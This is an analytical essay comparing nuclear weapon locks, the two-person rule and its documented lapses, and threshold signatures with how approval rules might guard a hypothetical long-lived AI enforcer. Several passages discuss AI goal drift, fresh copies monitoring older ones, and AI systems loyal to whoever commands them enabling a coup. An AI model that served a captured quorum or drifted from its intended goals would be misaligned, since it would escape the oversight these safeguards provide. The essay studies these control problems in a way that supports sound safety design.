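# Requiring several parties to approve changes to critical systems: nuclear locks, key ceremonies, threshold signatures and AI enforcers

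## What it means to require several people to change a system

An AI enforcer is an AI system that applies a fixed set of rules to people or institutions over a long time. None exists at present. The rules might be a treaty banning a class of weapon, or a country's constitution. The system would interpret them, look for breaches and act against whoever committed one. Its designers must decide who can change it. If anyone with access can edit the enforcer, they can use it for their own ends and exempt themselves from rules that still bind everyone else. But if nobody can edit it, its faults can't be repaired, and a badly drafted clause stays in force for as long as the system runs.

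The usual compromise is to allow changes but require several people to approve them. The idea is much older than AI. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons, banks to large payments, and the administrators of the internet's address directory to its master signing key. Some developers of blockchain software (programs that many computers run jointly, often to hold money) also apply it to upgrades. Most of the evidence about how to guard an AI enforcer has to come from these systems, because they have track records, including failures, and AI enforcers don't.

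### How long an enforcer could last

How much the choice matters depends on how long an enforcer could keep operating. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes a serious argument that it could do so for a very long time. The paper assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It then examines what an institution staffed by such systems could do that human institutions can't.

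Their first claim is that AGI could help an institution preserve its founders' thinking. A written constitution records very little of what its drafters thought, and once they are dead nobody can ask them about a case they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store an entire artificial mind that had spent a long time discussing edge cases with the founders, and start it up whenever a question arose. If the institution keeps many copies and random damage strikes them independently, the chance that damage alters the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. With copies spread across the world, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

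The second claim, that the institution could keep pursuing the same goal, is harder to show. An AI system has to learn about a changing world to act in it, and learning might shift its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose several checks. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what the case requires, and let it decide. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their verdicts, or have fresh copies supervise those that had been running for years. An especially cautious institution could keep its systems away from any argument that destabilized them, which would preserve the goal but halt philosophical progress. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which applies the argument to an AGI enforcing a constitution, compares starting up the original system to summoning the ghosts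 of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

The third claim is that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The argument assumes a lot. Besides AGI, it needs a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intended. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough, since human-level systems would suffice and a dominant institution could take its time and prevent competition from unaligned systems. The argument also needs builders willing to make sacrifices for stability and, for the longest spans, an institution with no military or economic equal. It concludes only that such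 an institution is feasible. They briefly discuss whether anyone would want to build one, but don't claim that anyone will. They regard the first and third steps as solid and the second as less certain, because they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

Forethought argues that lasting entrenchment is fairly likely, partly because rulers who secure their position for ten years can use those years to secure the next twenty. This is a guess about how rulers would behave, though it has some historical support. Approval rules would matter even over much shorter periods, because an enforcer that runs for sixty years will outlast the careers of nearly everyone who first had authority over it.

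Finnveden and colleagues note that a stable institution could still let certain people change it. They think it is plausibly good to build one that resists all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A group of people who must jointly approve amendments would be one such source.

But requiring people to approve changes brings back the problem of succession, which the machines were supposed to remove. Finnveden and colleagues list succession among the things that have destabilised past regimes, since a leader dies and the next one has other ideas. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, gives the example of North Korea, where each handover introduced some variation despite efforts to keep the regime as it was. How much succession has mattered is unclear. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that it was by far the largest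 source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. An institution made of AI systems could escape the problem because they needn't die. But the people who approve amendments will die, resign or fall out with each other, and somebody has to pick their replacements. Even if the enforcer preserves its rules exactly, the arrangement is no more stable than the process for appointing these people.

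### Keys, thresholds and signatures

Suppose a bank vault has two locks, and the manager has the key to one and the head cashier has the key to the other, so neither can open the vault alone. Both are key-holders, meaning people or bodies whose approval, given with a physical or cryptographic key, counts towards a required number called the threshold. The threshold here is two out of two. The bank could instead install a lock that opens for any three of five officers, which is a 3-of-5 rule. The general form is t-of-n, where t is the threshold and n is the number of key-holders. Any group of key-holders large enough to meet the threshold is a quorum.

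The two-person rule demands more than a threshold of two. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it *dual authorization* and defines it as requiring the presence and actions of at least two authorised people, each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. A cashier who turns the key because the manager said so, without looking at what leaves the vault, has met the threshold but broken the two-person rule. The lock still opens because it registers only the keys, so whether people pay attention depends on training and habit.

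Split knowledge means dividing a secret so that no one person knows all of it. Suppose the vault has an eight-digit combination, and the manager knows the first four digits and the cashier the last four. That fits the loosest of NIST's definitions of *split knowledge*, but it is a poor way to divide the combination, because a dishonest manager has only 10,000 combinations left to try instead of 100 million. The strictest definition concerns cryptographic keys divided mathematically into pieces called shares. If rebuilding the key takes k shares, someone with k − 1 of them learns nothing about the key except possibly its length.

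Newer systems replace metal keys with digital signatures. The signer's computer generates two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. It uses the private key to turn a message, such as a payment order or a software update, into a signature, a short piece of data that is valid only for that message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't forge one, and changing even one letter of the message makes the check fail. The computers running an AI enforcer could therefore reject every update that lacked signatures from enough key-holders, without relying on a clerk who might be persuaded to make an exception. A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key on that exact message, but it doesn't prove that the key's owner was the one who used it or that the owner had read the message. A group can also hold a single private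 key in shares and sign with it jointly, and NIST (2026) has called for public submissions of schemes that do this.

### Four powers over a system

"Control" of a system can mean at least four things: the power to use it, to stop it, to change its rules, or to choose who may do any of these. An arrangement that protects one of these powers well may leave another unprotected.

| Power | In a bank vault | In an AI enforcer | Real cases |
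|---|---|---|---|
| Using it | Taking money out | Ordering action in a particular case | Unlocking or launching nuclear weapons; bank payments; signing with the internet's root key; spending from a shared blockchain account, or losing the keys to it; releasing an AI model |
| Stopping it | Shutting the vault for the day | Suspending enforcement | Emergency pauses of blockchain systems |
| Changing its rules | Raising the limit on withdrawals | Amending a rule, or retraining the system that reads it | Blockchain upgrades; a switch to a new signature algorithm; amendments to an AI developer's safety policy |
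| Choosing the people | Appointing the manager and the cashier | Naming key-holders and their successors | Replacing the people who guard the root key; elections to blockchain councils |

Launching a missile or making a payment uses a system rather than changing it. Two officers who can fire a missile together have no say over the policy on when to fire it, and they don't appoint their replacements. So the nuclear and banking cases, which have the longest histories, are good evidence on whether a second person reliably stops the first, but much weaker evidence on whether a group will amend rules wisely. Uses also tend to repeat, so a bank officer who has seen thousands of payment orders can notice an odd one. A rule change is new by nature, and the person approving it has to judge whether it is a good idea as well as whether it is genuine.

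Holding one of these powers can also amount to holding another. Someone who can change the rules can add permission to use the system, and someone who can stop an enforcer can suspend the law until it restarts. Choosing the key-holders is the slowest of the four powers and probably the strongest, because whoever appoints them for long enough can fill a quorum with allies. If five of seven key-holders must approve an amendment but one official appoints all seven, that official can eventually control the outcome alone.

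### Capture and deadlock

An approval rule can fail by letting the wrong change through or by blocking a necessary one. The first failure, capture, happens when one party gains control of a quorum by theft, deception, pressure or appointment. The second, deadlock, happens when too few key-holders are able or willing to approve a change the system needs. Lockout is permanent deadlock caused by the loss of too many keys. Both dangers exist even with a single key-holder. Vassilev of NIST, quoted in Security Magazine, points out that individuals can be corrupt, and that they also fall ill and take holidays.

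Under a t-of-n rule, someone trying to capture the system needs t key-holders, while n − t + 1 absences or refusals are enough for deadlock. With 3-of-5, both numbers are three, compared with one for a single key-holder. With 4-of-5, capture takes four people, but deadlock takes only two. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of key-holders, raising the threshold makes capture harder and deadlock easier by the same amount. NIST likewise describes threshold cryptography as typically involving a trade-off between security properties, including the secrecy of keys and the availability of the system. Adding key-holders can improve protection against both failures, but it means finding, vetting and eventually replacing more people. The odds of either failure also depend on how independent the key-holders are, since five people who work for the same employer may be a single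 target.

Both failures would be worse in an AI enforcer than in a vault. In human institutions, the last defence against capture is that staff may refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korean commanders who did so during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and warns that AI systems loyal to whoever commands them would remove that check. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI would be catastrophic if it served someone staging a coup. One remedy the article suggests is to require several parties to authorise the use of autonomous weapons. An enforcer would need the same rule for amendments, since a captured quorum could rewrite what the machines are loyal to.

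Deadlock between keyholders is usually the safer failure for a vault, because the money stays where it was, but an AI enforcer keeps enforcing while its keyholders are deadlocked. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties who distrust each other might jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. Two countries that did so would presumably each insist on holding a key. If the system turned out to misread a clause in a way that favoured one country, a 2-of-2 rule, which requires both keys for any change, would let that country keep the error in place indefinitely by refusing to sign the repair.

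## Permissive action links: coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside or attached to a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, so soldiers who have the weapon can't use it if someone else holds the code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, mainly because it had put many nuclear weapons in places where it didn't fully control them.

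### The sentry on the runway

By 1960 many American weapons in Europe were mounted on allied aircraft and missiles. US law required the weapons to stay in American custody in any situation short of war. That November and December, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, visited 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, to see how custody worked in practice. Harold Agnew, who ran the weapons division at Los Alamos, went along as scientific adviser.

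The details of the best-known story from the trip are uncertain, including whether the airfield was German or Turkish. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* attributes it to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. In the story, an allied aircraft stood on the runway with fully operational nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

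The committee concluded that American custody was largely a fiction and that the United States in practice shared possession of the weapons with its hosts. It also distrusted the politics of some hosts, particularly Italy and Turkey. It proposed, among other things, a new way of arming and disarming weapons that would prevent misuse.

Agnew had already seen a device that could do this, though it was built for another purpose. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, traces the lock to a routine briefing that Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, gave Agnew in 1960. Its engineers were trying to prevent accidents. They could fit a missile warhead with a sensor that kept it from arming until the sensor detected the forces of flight, but a demolition charge that soldiers carry to its target isn't subjected to such distinctive forces. Don Wilkes,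 a Sandia engineer, had therefore invented a switch that closed only when it received a specific series of electrical pulses from outside. After the trip, Agnew realised that the same switch could keep a weapon unusable until someone in authority supplied the series.

### Kennedy's order

The armed services were wary of the locks because they feared losing their independence and feared that a faulty lock would disable weapons in a crisis. During 1961, three high-level committees, chaired by the services or by defence officials, studied the question. Stevens reports that some of their studies recommended no locks, on the grounds that physical security was sufficient. The services also objected to Sandia's name for the device, "prescribed action link", and insisted on "permissive".

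Wiesner set out four purposes a lock could serve in a memo of 29 May 1962, which Kennedy attached to his order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), also known as NSAM 160. Each purpose was technically harder to achieve than the one before. The first was to stop a lone psychotic. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, and the third was to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle. The fourth was to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought existing precautions already dealt with the psychotic, at least in part. He also thought full protection against seizure would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, which nobody had yet developed.

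He offered five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert, and he estimated that it would be finished by June 1963. On 6 June Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every nuclear weapon dispersed to NATO commands in Europe, whether American or allied forces held it, and was due by August 1964. Congress provided an extra $23 million. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although *Nuclear Command and Control* puts it afterwards. During the crisis the Jupiters in Turkey still had no PALs, so Kennedy had to rely on an instruction to the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without his explicit permission.

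The military found the locks easier to accept for two reasons. First, they let commanders scatter weapons more widely in a crisis, making the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, without giving up control of them. According to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, Kennedy and his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy had stopped sending weapons to the European allies until plans for the locks were under way, so anyone who wanted more weapons in Europe had a reason to want PALs. Second, Wiesner conceded in his memo that any level of command could hold the codes, and that the president could release them to the American custodian in the field if circumstances demanded it. That would restore exactly the readiness and control that existed before.

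### From combination locks to self-disabling weapons

The early locks were simple, and later ones added longer codes and penalties for guessing.

| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | Blocks an arming part or access to the weapon; later versions let two people hold half the combination each |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugs in a portable device to enter the code |
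| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; works from the cockpit; crews can check the code, change it or relock the weapon |
| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disable the bomb; possibly just a late model of category B |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, so one message can unlock a chosen group of weapons; other codes are for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to D, with a longer code |

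The divided combination has the same weakness as the shared vault combination, because someone who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try. (Accounts differ on whether the lock had four digits or five, but in the five-digit version both people knew the middle digit, so each still had only two to guess.) Limiting wrong guesses helps more than adding a few digits, because without a limit a patient thief can try all 10,000 four-digit codes. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the weapons laboratories found that people couldn't reliably use codes of more than 12 digits in battlefield conditions.

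A lock is little use if a thief can take the weapon apart and bypass it. In 1961 designers at the Livermore laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and began work on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this was feasible. In categories D and F, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock permanently disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. By the 1980s specialists believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory couldn't detonate one without the code. Official claims have been more modest. Admiral Gerald Miller told Congress in 1976 that the locks were meant to reduce the probability of an unauthorised detonation, and the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines their purpose as delaying unauthorised people while allowing access to authorised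 ones.

Sandia also had its own people attack the locks. Stevens recounts that a National Security Agency facility spent about two weeks trying to work out the code of a prototype and failed. John Kane, a Sandia engineer dissatisfied with that result, then found a way to do it. The laboratory later set up a permanent team to make such attacks. Kane worked in the same division as the lock's inventor, and Stevens concludes that a tester's deep knowledge of the technology may matter more than independence from the designer.

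The locks' inner workings are mostly secret. A declassified 1961 memo describes the prototype as a coded receiver, placed where it was hard to reach, that interrupted the arming circuits until the correct signal arrived. There is good evidence that later models use cryptography, but how they use it can only be inferred. One popular suggestion is that the code decrypts information the weapon needs to detonate. This would be a sensible design, but no public document confirms it. The chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a related problem in managing the codes. A technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery shouldn't learn how to unlock all the others, so each weapon's code must be derived from a master code in a way that doesn't let anyone work out the master code from it. According to the chapter, American systems now use public-key cryptography for this, but a 1998 Sandia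 survey recorded only an undeployed prototype.

### Unlocking a weapon and ordering its use

A PAL code unlocks a nuclear weapon but does not authorize anyone to use it. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, distinguish the legal and political authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to do so. Enabling codes, including PAL codes, give that ability. The US president carries authentication codes, which prove that the person giving an order is entitled to give it. These codes do not unlock a bomb, so nobody could have used them for that when Jimmy Carter's went to the dry cleaner's with his clothes, or when the FBI took Ronald Reagan's with his clothes while he was in hospital after being shot.

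Releasing a nuclear weapon assigned to a NATO ally requires two orders. Under the Defense Department's manual, NATO commanders send the mission order to the allied unit that will deliver the weapon, and American commanders send a separate order to the American unit guarding it. The guards hand over the weapon only after valid orders have arrived through both channels. This means the alliance and the United States must both approve, but the rule depends on people following the procedure. The coded lock adds a safeguard because allied troops who seized the weapon would still lack the code.

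These arrangements are meant to satisfy two conflicting demands: the weapons should always fire on a legitimate order and never without one. Lewis and Tertrais explain that the political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. In the terms used for key-holders, failing to fire on a legitimate order is deadlock, and firing without one is capture.

Donald Cotter, one of two Sandia engineers who helped officers in Europe devise a system for releasing PAL codes, later described the dilemma they faced. If too many places hold a code, someone at one of them may misuse it, but if too few do, an enemy can destroy them all and leave the weapons locked. This dilemma explains why the US military has spread PAL codes fairly widely, though not as far as the commanders of individual weapons, while holding the authorisation codes much more closely. The planners gave high priority to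 surviving an attack.

Keeping a code at more sites makes it less likely to be lost but more likely to leak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose any one site holding the code can release it (a 1-of-n rule), and each site independently has a 1% chance of leaking it and a 50% chance of being destroyed in an attack. With one site, the risk of a leak is 1% and the risk of losing the code is 50%. With ten sites, the risk of losing it falls to 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1%, but the risk of a leak rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, about 9.6%. The true risk of loss would be higher, because a real enemy would aim at all ten. Dividing the code into shares, so that any three of the ten sites could rebuild it, would reduce the risk of a leak, and the code would still survive the loss of up to seven sites. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes this as the approach taken when worry grew in the late 1970s that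 a Soviet strike on the leadership could leave the arsenal intact but useless.

Documents released to the National Security Archive confirm that American presidents also gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies, for example against incoming bombers.

A code also remains usable after the order it came with has ended. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) examines what would happen after a limited American strike. It covers the unlock codes for long-range missiles, which are separate from the locks on warheads, but the same reasoning applies to both. A president who worried about losing contact with launch crews might also send them codes for follow-up strikes, or even the universal code that unlocks everything. If the fighting then stopped, the crews would still have those codes. Replacing them takes about a day at a missile base and can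 take weeks for a submarine, because someone has to deliver the new codes physically. Blair and colleagues conclude that no command system can combine the flexibility that war demands with tight control, and they recommend relying less on limited strikes.

### Weapons without locks

Kennedy's programme took far longer than planned, even though the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it precedence over other work. In July 1964, a month before the estimated finish, the Pentagon sent Bundy a revised schedule with requirements running into 1966, attached to the US Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964). Some of the difficulty was in the field, where, according to Stevens, batteries and chargers were unreliable and some of the soldiers who had to use the equipment were extremely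 resentful.

In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. The US Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, learned that many of the tactical nuclear weapons in the region had no PALs, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted those weapons. This was almost exactly the danger that the congressmen had described after their tour, and it took another two years to finish fitting the locks. Even then, many of the locks were primitive. Wiesner had proposed mechanical combination locks in 1962 as a stopgap for bombs that couldn't easily take the electromechanical kind, but in 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

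The navy stayed outside the system for longer. It argued, reasonably, that weapons at sea face little risk of capture and have no foreign custodian, and that a submarine may be unable to receive a code when it needs one. It relied instead on procedures that involve much of the crew, and used PALs only when certain weapons came ashore. American missile submarines got their own coded control only in the 1990s. The extent of the exemption is a little odd, because the programme Kennedy chose had expressly included the weapons of attack aircraft on carriers in European waters.

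### What the lock leaves to politics

PALs do very well at ensuring that whoever arms the weapon has the code, but they don't determine who should have it. As Wiesner's concession to the military shows, a president could lock every weapon in Europe and then restore the previous control arrangements by sending the code to the custodians, with no change to the hardware. A code can also be so widely known that it protects nothing. Bruce Blair said this was true of the eight zeros on Minuteman missiles, though the air force disputes this.

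Whoever holds the codes can have more control over a nuclear weapon than whoever possesses it. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but couldn't operate it, because Russia controlled the codes and command system. When Americans discussed sharing PAL technology with Pakistan, Pakistani officials feared that it would contain a hidden switch that the United States could use to turn off their weapons. Countries that agreed to be bound by an AI enforcer would have the same worry about whoever built its locks, and giving each country an equal number of keys wouldn't remove that worry.

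Changing an enforcer's rules would involve the same division between lock and politics. Its computers could count the approvals for an amendment, but some other process would have to choose the key-holders. The enforcer could improve on a PAL by using digital signatures, each valid only for one exact message, so that approving one amendment needn't authorize another. A PAL's unlock code isn't tied to a particular use, so it keeps working after the reason for releasing it has passed.

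A nuclear weapon and an AI enforcer behave differently when nobody enters a code. A weapon whose PAL stays locked remains inert, which is nearly always the safe result outside wartime, whereas an enforcer with locked rules keeps applying them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a closer equivalent to a PAL, in which AI chips would need periodic authorisation from whoever provides the computing power and would have tamper-evident seals and other physical protection. This is meant to make stolen or smuggled chips less useful, and the paper doesn't claim it would be perfectly secure. An enforcer running on such chips would stop if approvals stopped arriving, but any group of key-holders large enough to withhold approval could then suspend the law by doing nothing.

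## The two-person rule in US nuclear forces and how it lapsed

A coded lock stops people who don't have the code, but it protects much less against the mechanics, guards and launch officers who handle nuclear weapons every day. For these people, the US armed forces rely on a second person. Under the US Air Force's current rules, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain critical parts of one. Each person present must be able to spot a wrong act, as any two-person rule demands, and must also have passed a reliability screening and trained for the work. An unqualified visitor needs two escorts, because with one escort, only one person could detect a wrong act.

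Leaving someone alone with a chance to tamper is a violation even if that person touches nothing, and colleagues must report it. The rules allow sensible exceptions, such as letting someone use a lavatory alone inside the restricted zone if it gives no access to the weapon. In a 2013 version of the US Air Force's rules, the stated purpose was to ensure that a lone individual could not carry out an unauthorised act. In the current version, it is to minimise and detect opportunities for such an act, which is more realistic given the record.

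### How a crew launches a missile

The land-based part of the US arsenal consists of Minuteman missiles in silos, and two officers in an underground launch control centre operate ten of them. According to an air force account by Wiese, *The myth of the big red button*, the crew first enables the missile, which is like cocking a pistol, and then the two officers turn a key and three other switches at the same moment. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

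All this produces only one "launch vote", and a missile needs two votes from two separate crews. A squadron has five control centres, so the threshold between centres is 2-of-5, with a 2-of-2 rule inside each centre. A launch from the ground therefore takes at least four officers.

The other crews can also intervene. The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required a launch command from a single centre to wait at least 30 minutes, or six hours on one version of the system, so that other centres could notice and cancel it. Wiese adds that several centres together can override one that tries to block a properly ordered launch. The designers were therefore guarding against both unauthorized launches and blocked ones. Reliability screening has the same two aims, since it looks for people who might launch without an order as well as people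 who might not turn the key when they get one.

### The eight zeros

A crew now needs a code to enable a missile, and doesn't receive it until a launch order arrives. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, said that until 1977 the crews already had the code, which was eight zeros. According to Blair (2015), a panel in each centre had eight dials, and the missiles would accept a launch command only if the dials were set to 00000000. He said the crews knew this and had to confirm the setting as part of their checklist.

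The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether this was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, the military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair answered with air force documents. A manual in force in 1973 shows the panel with every dial at zero and gives this as the setting "under normal conditions". That phrase allows for a different setting in wartime, but the manual's launch checklist has no step for entering a code, and a crew member only turned a switch. A step for entering an unlock code first appears in the manual of March 1978.

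Blair's best evidence comes from Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles. Its official history for 1977 records that SAC needed to end the control centres' independent ability to launch by removing the enable code from them. This matters more than whether the code was all zeros, because the crew had it in the room and could use it whatever the digits were. The air force's denial might even be literally true, because the 1973 manual also mentions a "secure code" that became available when the crew member turned the switch, and the air force may not have counted the dial setting as a code. But Blair's complaint that its reply misled Congress seems fair, because the reply described the later procedure as the practice of the 1970s and left out the 1977 change.

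SAC made that change to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, and to compensate it let one officer nap during the shift. Blair says that crews had always slept on duty in breach of the two-person rule, and that the air force had tolerated it. Once SAC officially permitted the naps, it needed something to do the sleeping officer's job. Under a programme called Rivet Save, it removed the code from the control centres and installed a new panel, which could enable the missiles only after the crew had dialled in a code sent with the launch order.

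So a technical lock replaced a human check, and in one respect the lock was better. Two officers who conspired could always defeat a rule that relied on them watching each other, but they couldn't enable anything without the code. However, the lock protects only against a launch, while a colleague who is awake might notice a broken seal, a stranger in the room or a missing document. The air force understood this, and the 1996 rules require both officers to be awake in certain situations, such as when a visitor is in the centre, the launch authenticators are out of their locked container, or the blast door is open.

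### A nap and an open door

The blast door at the bottom of the lift shaft is made of heavy steel and held shut by 12 hydraulic pins. In 2013 the air force caught two crews, one at Minot in North Dakota and one at Malmstrom in Montana, who had left it open while one officer slept. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the air force gave both crew commanders and their deputies administrative punishments. The air force said that other safeguards had kept the missiles secure. An intruder would have had to get past patrols, cameras and a guarded building on the surface before reaching the door.

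Officials who knew the missile force told reporters that crews had done the same thing many more times without anyone noticing. No count of these violations exists, but the Associated Press (2013) reported that one of the Minot officers admitted to numerous earlier ones. At Malmstrom, the officer who had been asleep lied about the door at first, then confessed and said her commander had encouraged the lie.

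The Malmstrom case shows a weakness in the two-person rule that more training wouldn't necessarily fix. The rule works if each person has a reason to object to what the other does. Here both officers presumably found it convenient to leave the door open, and once they had, each had a reason to keep quiet because both faced punishment if either reported it.

Blair pointed out that the lapse could have prevented an authorised launch as well as allowed an unauthorised one. If an intruder had obtained the codes, the Pentagon might have had to cancel them, and the president might have been unable to launch strategic weapons until the Pentagon issued new ones.

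### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

The best-documented failure happened in August 2007. The air force was retiring a type of cruise missile and flying the missiles from Minot to Barksdale, a base in Louisiana, after removing their nuclear warheads. Each B-52 bomber carried 12 missiles, six on each of two racks called pylons. On 30 August the six missiles on one pylon still had their warheads.

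The incident began with paperwork, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), written by advisers to the Pentagon. Staff at Minot had replaced one of the pylons scheduled for the flight with another whose parts would expire sooner. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work. Those documents still listed the original pylon, which nobody had prepared for the flight because it was no longer supposed to go.

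Four groups then had to check the missiles before take-off.

| Group | What it had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the store | Check every weapon inside before any other work began, which takes about 45 minutes | Made no proper check and missed the warheads |
| Convoy crew, which tows the missiles to the aircraft | Verify what each missile carried, then attach the trailer | Attached the trailer while the first check was still under way |
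| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the missiles before accepting them | Accepted them without the required check |
| Aircrew | Check every missile on both pylons | Looked at one pylon, which held the inert missiles |

The detail about the aircrew comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008). The bomber flew 1,400 miles and sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew came to unload it, followed the procedure and found the warheads. For 36 hours, nobody had known where the six weapons were or noticed they were missing.

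The Defense Science Board found that procedures had slipped at the B-52 bases generally, and the bomber was Barksdale's own, so Barksdale did not necessarily have better habits than Minot. Crews had started doing the first two jobs at once to save time. They had once marked inert missiles with orange cones and placards on several sides, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. The air force had also stopped requiring each group to check serial numbers and sign for the weapons as it took them over, on the grounds that bomber weapons moved only within the base. It kept the signatures for missile warheads, which travel on public roads to their silos.

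The board concluded that the procedures had been "compromised for expedient work processes", without proper review by anyone above the bases' wing commanders. Some interviewees didn't think the instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it. The crews' belief that the missiles were inert may also explain why they skipped the checks, although the checklist was the same for live and inert missiles. Inspectors hadn't noticed the decline, and Minot had passed all its previous inspections. General Larry Welch, who led the board's inquiry, told the Senate that inspections had become so narrow that they no longer really showed whether a unit was ready.

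The weapons never left air force custody. Afterwards the air force temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear work, withdrew the Minot bomber wing's certification for several months and reassigned three colonels.

Procedure required any mistake to get past four independent groups, but all four started from the same wrong belief, and each could assume that the previous one had checked. Key-holders for an AI enforcer could easily end up in the same position. If five of them approve an amendment after reading only the same staff summary, an error in the summary gets through with five valid signatures, and adding more key-holders would help very little.

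### The rule stops below the president

All these checks apply to people who carry out orders. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no second person has to agree. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a policy the National Security Council adopted in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The authority rests mainly on policy and tradition, with support from the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

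The president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack began as a restraint on the armed forces. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *The President and the Bomb* (2016) that after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman forbade further atomic attacks without his express permission. Truman didn't regard the bomb as an ordinary military weapon and wanted an elected civilian to decide on its use. During the early Cold War, the generals were often keener on nuclear weapons than the presidents were, so giving the decision to the president made an attack less likely, though the arrangement wasn't designed to protect against the president himself.

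The president's subordinates might not stop a reckless order, though many people assume somebody would. The defence secretary has no veto, and a determined president could bypass the secretary altogether. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but Knight-Boyle notes that they aren't lawyers and that the law of war is open to interpretation. They are also trained to obey. In 1973 Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president, and the air force dismissed him. James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, is said to have told commanders in 1974 to check with him before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon, but historians dispute the story.

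The war with Iran has made the subject pressing again. Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, written early in the war, argues that the command system exists to confirm quickly that an order comes from the president, and that neither law nor the bureaucracy would be likely to restrain Donald Trump. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape' in Iran* that Congress and senior officials should restrain him. Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* that by 1 November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

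### Whether a second person should have to approve

The argument for a second approver is that any one person may be ill, drunk, badly advised or wrong. The armed forces accept this about everyone who deals with nuclear weapons except the president. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, raises a good question for people who trust officers to refuse a mad order. If they think somebody should have a veto, why not write it down and say who has it? An informal veto leaves everyone, including the enemy, guessing in a crisis.

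Defenders of sole authority can point to a study of how successive presidents handled it, summarised by Kos in *A Sobering Duty*. It found that most were horrified by the war plans they inherited and tried to avoid using nuclear weapons. This is mildly reassuring, but there have been few presidents, and a single exception could be disastrous.

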